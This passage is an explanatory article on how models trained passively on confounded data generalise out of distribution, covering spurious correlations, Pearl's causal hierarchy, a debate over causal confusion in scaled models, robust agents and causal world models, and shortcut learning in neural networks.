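# Out-of-distribution generalisation of passively trained models from confounded data

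## What is confounded data, and what is passive learning?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on data from a different distribution from its training data, such as X-rays from a hospital that supplied none of the training images. Confounded data make this hard. Data are confounded when two things in them vary together for a reason other than one causing the other. A model can then get the right answers using the wrong feature, and the mistake stays hidden until the two features stop varying together. Passive learning means learning from a fixed set of data that the learner had no part in choosing. It makes the problem worse because the learner cannot collect an example that would show which feature is the right one. Large language models are the main practical case. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, which contains many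 kinds of correlations, along with reports of experiments and explanations of why things happen.

### Two rules that fit the same data

In a simple game, an agent sees four objects and earns a reward for picking one particular object. In every training round, the rewarded object is the only red one and the only square one. In the test, one object is red and a different one is square.

| Stage | Objects | "Pick the odd colour" chooses | "Pick the odd shape" chooses |
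|---|---|---|---|
| Training | red square, blue circle, blue circle, blue circle | red square | red square |
| Test | red circle, blue square, blue circle, blue circle | red circle | blue square |

The game simplifies an experiment from *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022), in which the training target stood out in colour, shape and texture at once.

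Both rules achieve perfect accuracy in training, and more rounds of the same kind would not distinguish them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such a setting underspecified, meaning that several features each allow 100 per cent accuracy on the training set and nothing in that set favours one over another. Colour and shape are perfectly confounded here because they agree in every training example.

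If a red circle and a blue square sometimes appear together in training, the confounding is only partial. Researchers often control this with a number ρ between 0 and 1, the share of training examples in which the features disagree. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the task gets harder as ρ shrinks, and at ρ = 0 it becomes impossible without information from another source. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) likewise states that a model can distinguish a spurious feature from a dependable one only if the correlation fails in some training examples. Even with such examples, training can favour the dependable feature only weakly. If shape is the rewarded feature and one round in a hundred separates it from colour, the colour rule is still right 99 per cent of the time.

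The bottom row of the table is a deconfounded test, in which features that predicted the same label in training predict different labels. To find out which feature the model learned, the experimenter labels every test example once by colour and once by shape, then computes the model's accuracy under each labelling. If accuracy is high on the colour labels and poor on the shape labels, the model learned colour.

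Nothing in the training rounds makes the red circle a wrong answer. It is wrong only if the experimenter meant "shape" all along, and an experimenter could make the model fail either way by waiting to see which feature it had learned and then declaring the other one correct. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) discusses a well-known case of the same kind, in which an image classifier labels a cow in the desert as a camel. Cows are usually photographed on grass and camels on sand, so a classifier that relies on the background fits its training photographs well. The label counts as an error because the developer meant the classifier to identify the animal.

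Sometimes, though, the right answer depends on facts about the world. If a hospital always gives two drugs together and the patients' fevers drop, which drug lowered them doesn't depend on what anyone intended. A poor score on a deconfounded test can therefore mean that the model is wrong about what causes what, or merely that it learned a different task from the one its developer wanted. The training data don't determine the right answer in either case.

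### Where the agreement comes from

A shared cause is a common source of confounding. Ice-cream sales and burglaries rise and fall together over the year because warm weather increases both. The phase of the moon affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so these are also statistically related, though neither causes the other.

Selection is another source. *Nature versus nurture in galaxy formation* (2024), an astronomy paper with a primer on causal inference, gives the example of a disease that can put people in hospital, as can the vaccine against it in rare cases. Someone who studies only hospital patients will find a link between vaccination and disease that does not come from the vaccine's effect on the disease. Every patient is there for some reason, and ruling out one reason makes the other more likely.

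Many statisticians use "confounding" only for shared causes and call the hospital case selection bias. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) notes that "confounding" has "diverse and vague meanings" across the literature. The distinction hardly matters for a model learning from the resulting record, since in both cases two features go together for a reason that may not last. The wider sense, which includes selection, also covers the toy game, where red and square go together because of how the experimenter picked the rounds.

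"Spurious correlation" also has more than one meaning. In statistics it means a correlation that is not causal, whether it arises from coincidence or an outside variable, and the survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) starts from that meaning. Machine-learning researchers tend to use more practical definitions. Bell and Wang analysed 65 papers in their first round of reading and found very few that defined the term causally. Researchers instead considered whether a correlation was relevant to the task, whether it held up on unseen data, whether a human would have used it, or whether it did harm.

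Because OOD generalisation concerns unseen data, a spurious correlation is best understood here as one that holds in the training data but not in the conditions where people later use the model. This differs from the statistician's usage. For example, the correlation between tides and moonlight is not causal, but it is stable, and Bell and Wang point out that a model could predict the tide fairly well from the brightness of the night. They also describe a chest X-ray model that was supposed to detect pneumonia but had learned to detect a metal token that technicians lay on the patient before taking the picture. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position indicated the hospital, and the hospital indicated how common pneumonia was. The correlation between the token's position and pneumonia holds only while the model is used at the same hospitals.

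### Seeing and doing

Someone who sees a beach lit by a full moon can infer that the difference between high and low tide is probably large, but someone who lights the beach with floodlamps can't infer anything about the tide from the brightness. In causal inference, these two situations are written differently. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside.

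The two can point in opposite directions. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug raises the survival rate of resistant people from 70 to 100 per cent and lowers everyone else's from 30 per cent to zero. Doctors do not know who is resistant, but they prescribe the drug mainly to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant people develop in this population.

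| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing: survival among people who happened to get, or not get, the drug | 74% | 32% |
| Doing: survival if everyone got, or nobody got, the drug | 25% | 40% |

Someone relying on the medical records would recommend the drug, but giving it to the whole population would kill people. The records are misleading because about 74 per cent of those who took the drug were resistant, compared with 25 per cent of the population, and resistant people do well anyway.

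A causal graph makes the structure visible. It is a diagram of variables with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects:

resistance → blood pressure → drug → survival

resistance → survival

Resistance affects survival in two ways, one of which is through doctors' prescriptions. If everyone is given the drug, blood pressure no longer affects who gets it, and any remaining difference in survival between giving the drug and withholding it is caused by the drug.

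A structural causal model (SCM) adds an equation for each variable. In the definition that Bareinboim and colleagues use, an SCM has four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V inside the model; a set F of functions, one for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function has the form vᵢ ← fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), so a variable's direct causes inside the model (its "parents", paᵢ) and its background noise (uᵢ) determine its value. Running all the functions unchanged gives the distribution an observer would see. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged. A randomised trial does something similar, because it replaces the doctors' judgement with random assignment.

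The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which a short note, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, sets out with everyday examples:

- Association is about seeing: how should observing X change one's belief about Y, as when a symptom is evidence of a disease?
- Intervention is about doing: what will happen to Y if someone sets X, as when a person wonders whether an aspirin will cure a headache?
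- Counterfactuals are about imagining a different past: given what did happen, what would have happened had X been otherwise, as when the headache has gone and the person wonders whether it was the aspirin?

The drug example also includes a counterfactual. Only about 2 per cent of the people who died without the drug would have lived had they taken it. No experiment could measure that figure directly, because nobody can go back and give those patients the drug. According to the note, answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one, and Bareinboim and colleagues prove a precise version of this claim.

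### Passive does not mean observational

A passive learner is not necessarily limited to learning associations, because who chose the data is a separate question from whether anyone interfered with the system the data describe. Observational data come from a system that nobody interfered with, while interventional data show what happened after someone set a variable to a chosen value. A learner can receive either kind passively or collect it actively.

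| | Observational data | Interventional data |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive learning** | A model learns from a hospital's past records | A model reads a report of someone else's drug trial |
| **Active learning** | A toddler taps pictures on a screen to hear their names | A child tries batteries from a drawer to find the good ones |

People overlook the top right cell. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, argue that the data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads it, and that the same is true for a language model trained on the paper. Animal and human learning offer parallels. *Chimpanzees use observed temporal directionality to learn novel causal relations* describes watching others intervene as an effective way to learn causal sequences, and *Do it yourself*, a study of human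 learning, notes that on a simple rational view evidence is equally informative whoever carries out the test. This holds only if the other person tests the right hypotheses, because a passive learner cannot choose the tests, just as the reader of a drug trial cannot ask for a dose that the trial left out.

"Active" has a wider meaning here than in much of machine learning, where active learning often means choosing which examples to have labelled. It covers all learning from data that the learner's own actions produce, even if those actions don't change the thing under study. In *Word learning from a tablet app*, some toddlers chose which objects they would hear named, while others of the same age received the same sequence without choosing. Tapping the screen changed what the child heard next but not the link between word and object. In contrast, the child with the batteries, an example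 from *Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, changes the thing under study and watches what follows.

Data that records actions can still be observational. The doctors in the drug example based their prescriptions on blood pressure, which depended on resistance, so their records are confounded. An action reveals a variable's effect without confounding when whoever takes it sets the variable independently of the other things that influence the outcome.

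The amount of interventional data in ordinary text is uncertain. On the Causal Bandits Podcast in December 2023, Andrew Lampinen of Google DeepMind pointed to scientific papers and to forum posts where programmers try one fix after another, but acknowledged that natural data may contain many more correlations and only occasional interventions. Lampinen also said that a language model is no longer passive once people use it, because each reply affects what the user says next.

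### How language models get their training

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual pipeline, which starts with pretraining on a huge body of text by next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the model learns to assign high probability to each token given all the tokens before it. Training maximises the sum over positions t of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, more specialised dataset, which in supervised fine-tuning consists of instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

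Behavioural cloning, a term from robotics and game-playing, means training a model to predict an expert's actions from a record of demonstrations, such as a human driver's steering at each moment of a journey. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a special case in which the text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the text is the expert. Results about agents that imitate demonstrations are therefore somewhat relevant to language models, even when the agents act in an environment of coloured shapes.

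*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) divides the training stages in a way that matches the passive–active distinction. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning fit a fixed external dataset, while reinforcement learning uses the model's own generations. How much a model intervenes during reinforcement learning depends on the task. A model that edits a program and runs it sees the consequences of its change, but a model that answers a maths question and receives a mark learns little about how its actions affect anything else.

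In 2023, Lampinen and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of a language model's learning took place in passive pretraining. The balance has since shifted. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) describes a massive move towards reinforcement learning. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used more computing power on its model after pretraining than was used to pretrain the base model.

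However, computing power is a poor measure of what a model learns. The Oxford essay estimates that each token of text supplies about 3 bits of information for most of pretraining, while a long chain of reasoning that ends in a pass or a fail supplies at most one bit for 10,000 tokens or more. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether a program works may be more useful than a bit about the wording of a stray comment. Still, the figures suggest that most of the breadth of a current model's knowledge comes from the passive stage, which includes learning from confounded data.

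## Why can confounded data not settle what causes what?

Training adjusts a model to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are on the training examples. For a rule f and n examples, the average loss is

L(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where xᵢ is what the model sees in example i, yᵢ is the right answer and ℓ measures the error. In the game with the coloured shapes, "pick the odd colour" and "pick the odd shape" choose the same object in every training round, so the two sums are equal term by term. A million more rounds of the same kind would add a million equal terms to each.

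Confounded data cannot help a Bayesian learner choose between the colour and shape rules either. Its posterior odds equal its prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that the two rules assign to the data. That ratio is 1 however much data there is, so a learner that starts with odds of three to one in favour of colour ends with the same odds. If a trained network favours one rule, the preference must come from something other than the data, such as the network's architecture, and only experiments can show which rule it favours.

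### Records that contain every combination

No training round in the game contains a red circle, which is an obvious gap in the data. Filling such gaps isn't always enough to show what causes what. Bareinboim and colleagues describe two worlds in which the hospital records contain every combination of treatment and outcome, yet no one can tell from the records whether the treatment works.

In one world, a fair coin decides whether each patient gets the treatment and a second coin decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the other, patients come in four equally common types:

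| Type | Gets the treatment? | Recovers? | Would recover if everyone got the treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
| B | No | No | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Consider two worlds with the same patient records. In one, separate coin flips decide who is treated and who recovers. In the other, the treatment would save patients of type B, who make up a quarter of the total, but they never get it. In both worlds a quarter of the patients fall into each combination of treatment and recovery, so the records show no correlation between the two. Treating everyone would leave the recovery rate at 50 per cent in the first world but raise it to 75 per cent in the second.

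The records do rule out some answers. A quarter of all patients were treated and recovered, and another quarter were treated and did not. Treating everyone would not change these outcomes. Among the untreated half, anywhere from none to all could recover if treated. The recovery rate under universal treatment must therefore lie between 25 and 75 per cent, and adding more patients would not narrow that range.

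Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost any structural causal model (SCM), each level of Pearl's hierarchy contains facts that the levels below it do not determine. "Almost any" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is an SCM in which a variable Y simply copies X, since experiments then determine the counterfactuals too.

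However, the exceptions occur only between intervention and counterfactuals, never between association and intervention. For every SCM, there is a second SCM that produces the same observational data but implies a different result for some intervention. If variables in the first SCM affect one another, the second can have a single hidden variable that sets all of them, which reproduces every correlation without any of the effects. If no variable in the first affects another, the second adds an effect that can't be detected in the observational data, like the one in the table.

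The theorem assumes a finite number of variables, each with a finite number of values, and no causal loops. Otherwise it allows any functions and any hidden variables, and the result depends largely on allowing them. Someone who knows part of the causal graph can often rule out the twins. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore warn against reading the theorem as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of their field studies when observational data combined with some causal knowledge is enough.

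### Shorts, ice cream and sun

In June 2022 David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, and a co-author made a related argument in an AI Alignment Forum post, *Causal confusion as an argument against the scaling hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that training ever larger networks on ever larger fixed datasets to lower the average loss can provide a strong foundation for general competence. They argued that such training leaves a model confused about causes when an important variable is missing from the data, and that more varied data may not help.

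The post's example has three variables: whether someone wears shorts (X), whether they buy ice cream (Y) and whether the sun is out (Z). The model is given X and Y but not Z. A person in shorts buys ice cream with probability 90 per cent if it is sunny and 25 per cent if it is not. For a full calculation, we also assume that shorts have no effect on ice cream, that people wear them on 90 per cent of sunny days and 10 per cent of other days, and that half of all days are sunny.

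Out of 100 days, people then wear shorts on 45 sunny days and 5 dull ones, so 90 per cent of the days with shorts are sunny. This gives

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.835

P(Y = 1 | X = 0) = 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.315

If somebody instead makes everyone wear shorts, or makes nobody wear them, the weather stays as it was:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.575

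Giving away shorts would not change an ice-cream seller's chance of a sale, although a seller who trusted the correlation would expect it to rise from 31.5 to 83.5 per cent.

Using shorts to predict ice cream still reduces error on the training data. A model that does so has an average squared error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.24 for a model that ignores shorts and always predicts 57.5 per cent. Even a model that correctly represented shorts as having no effect on ice cream would use them, because they are a clue to the weather. In the coloured shapes example, the two rules fit the training data equally well, but here the rule that uses the spurious feature has the lower loss. The model goes wrong when the climate changes or when someone takes its prediction as advice about what to do.

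In a duller town, where only one day in ten is sunny, the same habits produce different numbers:

| | Half of days sunny | One day in ten sunny |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream among people who happen to wear shorts | 83.5% | 57.5% |
| Ice cream among people who happen not to | 31.5% | 25.8% |
| Ice cream if everyone, or nobody, had to wear shorts | 57.5% | 31.5% |

A model trained in the sunny town would predict far too many sales to people in shorts in the dull one. Adding the dull town to the training data does not solve this. If the model sees equal numbers of days from both towns and cannot tell the towns apart, it learns a figure of about 76.6 per cent for people in shorts, which is too low for one town and much too high for the other. The effect of shorts, by contrast, is zero in both towns.

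The post's formula for P(Y = 1 | X = 1) wrongly weights the sunny and dull cases by P(Z), the share of all days that are sunny. The correct weight is P(Z | X = 1), the share of sunny days among days when people wear shorts, because shorts are evidence of sun. With half of days sunny, the post's formula gives 0.575, which is the probability that Y = 1 when people are made to wear shorts, rather than when they are observed wearing them. The post's conclusion still holds because P(Z | X = 1) also depends on the climate, falling from 90 per cent in the sunny town to 50 per cent in the dull one.

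A model trained only to predict may later be used to make decisions, and its actions can create situations unlike anything in its training data, for example by handing out shorts on a cold day. Krueger and a co-author thought that models would probably pick up some spurious correlations during large-scale pretraining. They considered how well later fine-tuning could correct these to be the most important and most uncertain question.

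### Ways out that commenters proposed

One commenter replied that the training text is full of people discussing causes, so a model that learns to predict it has to learn general lessons, such as that correlation is not causation, and particular facts, such as that the moon causes tides. The commenter added that people, too, learn most of their science from books. Another disagreed, saying that babies learn about causes by dropping things and testing their parents' limits. The first commenter answered that this teaches basic physics, but that untrained people often draw false causal conclusions about more complicated matters.

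The reply about text is a good one, and the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't contradict it. A sentence saying that hot weather makes people both put on shorts and buy ice cream gives the model causal information that the table of shorts and sales lacks. But such sentences cover only relationships that someone has investigated and written about. A company's new sales figures come with no such explanation, so the model would need to apply the general lesson to them itself. The post accepts that models would probably learn to imitate human talk about causes, but doubts that they would do so robustly, and doubts still more that what a model can state would govern how it reasons internally.

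Another comment, headed *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, suggested that a deep network could infer the missing variable. It might learn from the correlation between shorts, sunscreen and ice cream to represent a common cause, much as Gregor Mendel inferred factors of inheritance without seeing a gene. The reply in defence of the post was that a model trained on fixed data, unlike Mendel, cannot intervene. It can form hypotheses about hidden variables, but it cannot determine which are right without interventional data or labels showing where each example came from.

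How much an inferred variable helps depends on how accurately the model infers it. Suppose the sunny town's records also contain a clue that matches the weather on 90 per cent of days and has no other connection with shorts or ice cream. Without the clue, shorts appear to raise ice-cream buying by 52 percentage points. Comparing only days on which the clue is the same reduces this false effect to about 32 points, and a clue that matches the weather on 99 per cent of days reduces it to about 5. A large model that combines many clues could therefore remove most of the error.

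The comment shows how a model might fill in a missing variable, such as the weather, but the model would still need some reason to treat that variable as a common cause. If the variable were a common effect, as hospital admission is of the disease and the vaccine, comparing cases with the same value of it would create a false association instead of removing one. The claim that the model can "never know" is too strong only if the model has helpful assumptions of its own.

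Compression also cannot settle the causal direction when the data cover only shorts and ice cream in one town. A model that predicts well can also encode its data briefly, and one commenter expected larger models to favour the true causal structure over shallow, confused patterns, because it would compress the data better. But "shorts cause ice cream" and "ice cream causes shorts" can describe exactly the same table, each with three numbers: how common one thing is, and how common the other is with and without it.

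The argument works better with many towns. Describing the table separately for each of N towns takes 3N numbers. A description that uses the sun takes N + 4, with one number per town for the share of sunny days and four for how often people wear shorts and buy ice cream in sun and in dull weather. For 100 towns that is 104 numbers instead of 300. Compression can therefore favour the true structure when the data come from many settings, the same mechanisms operate in all of them, and the model can tell the settings apart. It does not stop the model from using shorts to predict ice cream purchases when the weather is unknown. Another commenter expected a model to learn the causal account and keep the other correlations too.

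Several people suggested that fine-tuning could fix any remaining confusion, because a model might make mistakes when it first had to make decisions and then learn from them. One commenter cited evidence that pretrained networks already contain reliable features that they don't use, so retraining only the last layer could be enough. The post's authors replied that more training of the same kind on new data might just teach the model the spurious correlations in that data.

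In the two-town example, both sides could be right. If the model from the sunny town is trained further on ordinary records from the dull one, its prediction for people in shorts will fall from 83.5 to 57.5 per cent. That is accurate for people who choose to wear shorts, but the right figure for people who are given them is 31.5 per cent. If the new records instead come from days when someone handed out shorts at random, the model will learn from the same training procedure that shorts make no difference. Fine-tuning can correct a causal mistake if the new data contain the information the old data lacked.

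### What breaks the deadlock

Recording the missing variable is one solution. In a graph with arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and possibly from X to Y, setting X from outside removes the arrow into X. The distribution of Z stays the same, and so does the way Y depends on X and Z, which gives the back-door formula:

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y = y | X = x, Z = z) P(Z = z)

The formula compares cases that have the same value of Z, then averages the results, weighting each value of Z by how common it is in the whole population. The name comes from paths that start with an arrow pointing into X, such as shorts ← sun → ice cream. The formula works if Z blocks every such path and is not an effect of X. The data must also contain each value of X at each value of Z. If people wore shorts on every sunny day and on no other, nobody could tell from the records what happens on a sunny day without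 shorts.

Z need not be the hidden cause itself. In the drug example from Bareinboim and colleagues, resistance to the disease influenced doctors' prescriptions only through blood pressure, so recording blood pressure is enough. In that population, 23.75 per cent of people have high blood pressure. Everyone in that group who takes the drug survives, compared with about 1.6 per cent of those who take it without having high blood pressure. The formula gives

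0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 ≈ 0.25

which is the true survival rate if everyone takes the drug. The same calculation for withholding the drug gives 40 per cent, again correct. The analyst never learns who is resistant, but has to know that the graph is right.

Environment labels can help when nobody recorded Z. If the learner knows which town, hospital or website each example came from, it can detect that shorts predict ice cream much better in one place than in another. A relationship that stays the same across places is more likely to hold in a new one than a relationship that varies like this, although it may not be causal, as the tides and the moonlight illustrate. Labels don't help if all the environments have the same climate. Krueger and the co-author noted that information about environments may be hard to obtain, and they were unsure whether methods based on it work in practice.

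Intervening is a more direct way to find the cause. If we assign shorts by coin flip, wearing them no longer carries information about the weather, and P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). In the game of coloured shapes, a single round containing a red circle and a blue square is enough to identify the cause, if the learner finds out which one earns the reward.

The remaining option is to assume something in advance. One common assumption, faithfulness, is that variables are independent in the data only where the causal graph makes them so, and never because several influences happen to cancel. Bareinboim and colleagues note that such assumptions often allow researchers to recover parts of the causal graph from observational data. Someone who assumes faithfulness will conclude from the hospital records, which show no correlation, that the treatment does nothing, which is correct in the world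 of coins but wrong in the world with four types of patient. Faithfulness is not enough to identify the cause in the case of shorts and ice cream, because an effect in either direction or a common cause would produce a correlation.

### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that for a broad class of tasks, even a large network with other useful tendencies needs causal knowledge to cope with new conditions. If an agent makes good decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment, its behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a causal model of that environment.

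They measure how good a decision is by its regret, δ, which is how far the agent's expected payoff falls short of the best possible. The changes are "local interventions", which alter one variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or shifting it by a constant. The theorem also uses mixtures, in which one intervention happens with a certain probability and another happens otherwise. The agent is told which change has occurred but is not trained under the new conditions.

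Decisions can reveal causes. For example, a seller must stock either ice cream or soup, and a correct guess earns the same profit either way, so the best choice is ice cream whenever the chance that customers want it exceeds 50 per cent. One mixture of interventions forces the weather to be sunny with probability q and otherwise removes all demand for ice cream. Customers want ice cream with probability 0.9 in sun, so the chance of demand is 0.9q, and a perfect seller switches from soup to ice cream at q ≈ 0.56. An observer who sees the switch can divide 0.5 by 0.56 to recover the probability of demand in sun, about 0.9. The switching point in a second mixture, of forced sun and forced dull weather, then lets the observer calculate the probability of demand on dull days, 25 per cent. Putting customers in shorts never changes the seller's choice, which shows that shorts do not affect demand.

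Richens and Everitt generalise this idea. For almost all tasks that meet their assumptions, the best decisions under every mixture of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect the payoff, including those the agent cannot observe. If the decisions are only nearly optimal, with regret of up to δ, the reconstructed model is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

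In this result, the agent has "learned a causal model" only in the sense that its policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the same information as one. An outsider could extract that information by watching the agent under many interventions. The proof does not show that a network stores anything like a causal graph or uses one to choose actions. The result also requires the agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, which is a very demanding condition. Richens and Everitt expect robustness to fewer changes to require less causal knowledge. Some changes also do not count as interventions. For example, a switch to data from hospital patients only introduces a new selection bias, which does not fit naturally into their framework.

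The proof also covers only tasks in which the agent's decision does not affect the payoff by changing the environment, so it applies to classifying an X-ray but not to treating the patient. Richens and Everitt expected to be able to remove this restriction. The title of a later paper, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), suggests that this has been done. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) contains related theorems about robust decisions under uncertainty.

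The theorem implies that if a passive learner's training data do not determine the causal model, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these changes, however large the network. Richens and Everitt give the example of a classifier that predicts a label from features. Even with unlimited examples, it may learn how often each label and feature occur together but not whether the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, or the features cause the label.

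Even unlabelled data from the new setting may help show which variable causes the other. Suppose a learner knows that an outside intervention has made a disease more common. A symptom will also become more common if the disease causes it, but not if it causes the disease. The learner can therefore find the causal direction by counting symptoms among the new patients, without any new diagnoses.

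## Which feature does a model rely on when several fit equally well?

In the game with coloured shapes, both rules fit the training data equally well, but a trained network still gives an answer when the rules disagree on a test example. That answer depends on the network's architecture, its starting weights and how training adjusts them. *Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules over complex ones. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on a feature that is easy to learn and works in training but is not the one its developer intended. Most of the basic experiments on both date from 2018 to 2023. Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined them and corrected some of the conclusions.

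### How an easy feature crowds out a hard one

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the right answer. Each example pushes the model's output by an amount proportional to 1 − p, so an example that the model already classifies correctly with confidence has almost no further effect.

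Suppose a simple model adds a colour score and a shape score, each a weight multiplied by an input signal, and converts the total s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The two features always agree in training, but the colour signal is three times as strong. Both weights start at zero, and the colour weight grows three times as fast because each training update is proportional to the signal. Multiplying this larger weight by the stronger signal makes the colour score nine times the shape score, or nine-tenths of the total.

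When p reaches 0.99, the total is about 4.6, with 4.1 from colour and less than 0.5 from shape. The gradient is then a fiftieth of its initial size, so learning has nearly stopped. Given shape alone, the model would assign the right answer a probability of only 61 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if it had been trained to the same total without colour. When colour and shape indicate different answers in a deconfounded test, the model gives the answer indicated by colour a probability of over 97 per cent.

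In an example from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), every member of a class has one feature and only some also have a second. Either feature is enough to identify the class, but the trained network is not confident about an example that has only the second. The paper introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this kind of effect.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a more general version for very wide networks. When two features interact during training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. An accompanying experiment trained a small network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made a straight line sufficient, it used only the horizontal coordinate, even with longer training or a different optimiser.

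The same work discusses a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network can reach zero training loss by finding the arrows, and training then no longer pushes it to learn chess, even though every page shows positions and good moves. Starvation can help if the arrows also appear in the test, because a network that learned nothing else has avoided some overfitting.

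### Easy features against reliable ones

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images in which they controlled the shape, texture and colour of an object. They trained two image-recognition networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on labels that two of the features predicted perfectly, then measured how accurately a linear classifier could decode each feature from the network's activations. Colour was easier to decode than shape when both predicted the label, and shape was easier to decode than texture when those two did. The order was the same in untrained networks with random weights. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to decode than it had been before. Agents trained on the odd-one-out game also tend to favour colour.

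Their second experiment made the easy feature less reliable than the hard one. Each input was a string of 32 ones and zeros. Half the string carried a feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the other half carried one that depended on combinations of bits, not on any single bit. The hard feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time. A five-layer network trained on 256 examples still relied more on the easy feature, even when that feature matched the label only 80 per cent of the time.

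A more extreme result from the same year involved images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, with 0 always paired with a car and 1 with a truck. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Shah and colleagues found that none of their networks used the vehicle, and that larger networks, regularisation and ensembles made no difference. The 2026 paper reports that ranking features with a spectral analysis of training can find networks that do use the vehicle. Ordinary training therefore strongly favours the digit, even though such networks can learn to use the vehicle.

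These experiments did not establish how much ease matters by itself. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated a feature's *predictivity*, or how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. Their synthetic data had a core feature that matched the label 90 per cent of the time and a shortcut that matched it no more often. They made the shortcut more available by amplifying its signal. Both features were noisy, so even the best possible classifier would use both to some extent. They therefore measured *shortcut bias* as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

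When the features were equally predictive, deep networks relied more on whichever was more available. If that feature's signal was amplified enough, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive, for example when it matched the label 85 per cent of the time and its signal was 64 times as strong as the other feature's. The bias grew with the network's depth.

Linear models showed hardly any bias in Hermann and colleagues' data because the features there sometimes disagree. A linear model's loss then has a single minimum, and training moves towards it however strong each signal is. In the calculation above, the features always agree, so infinitely many weightings fit equally well, and signal strength determines which one training reaches. That model therefore relied on the stronger signal, even though it merely adds two scores.

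Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for a wide network with one nonlinear hidden layer: the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the strength of the feature's signal and μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes. A feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 1.28, and one that is right 85 per cent of the time has μ ≈ 1.04, so the network should be more sensitive to the less reliable feature once its signal is more than about 24 per cent stronger. The rule predicts which feature the network favours but not by how much, and the difference may be tiny near that threshold.

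In photographs, a feature can be more available simply because it is larger. When the colours of a circle and a square both indicated the label, an image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even if it was less predictive. This may partly explain why classifiers trained on animal photographs use the background, which often fills more of the picture than the animal does.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) traces the early bias to the raw data. In a set of coloured digits, the two main directions of variation among the pixels carry mostly colour. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks relied on a few coarse patterns in tasks where fine detail predicted the label better. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) makes availability harder to separate from predictivity,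 because its measure of a shortcut's availability rose as the shortcut became more predictive.

### What a few counterexamples change

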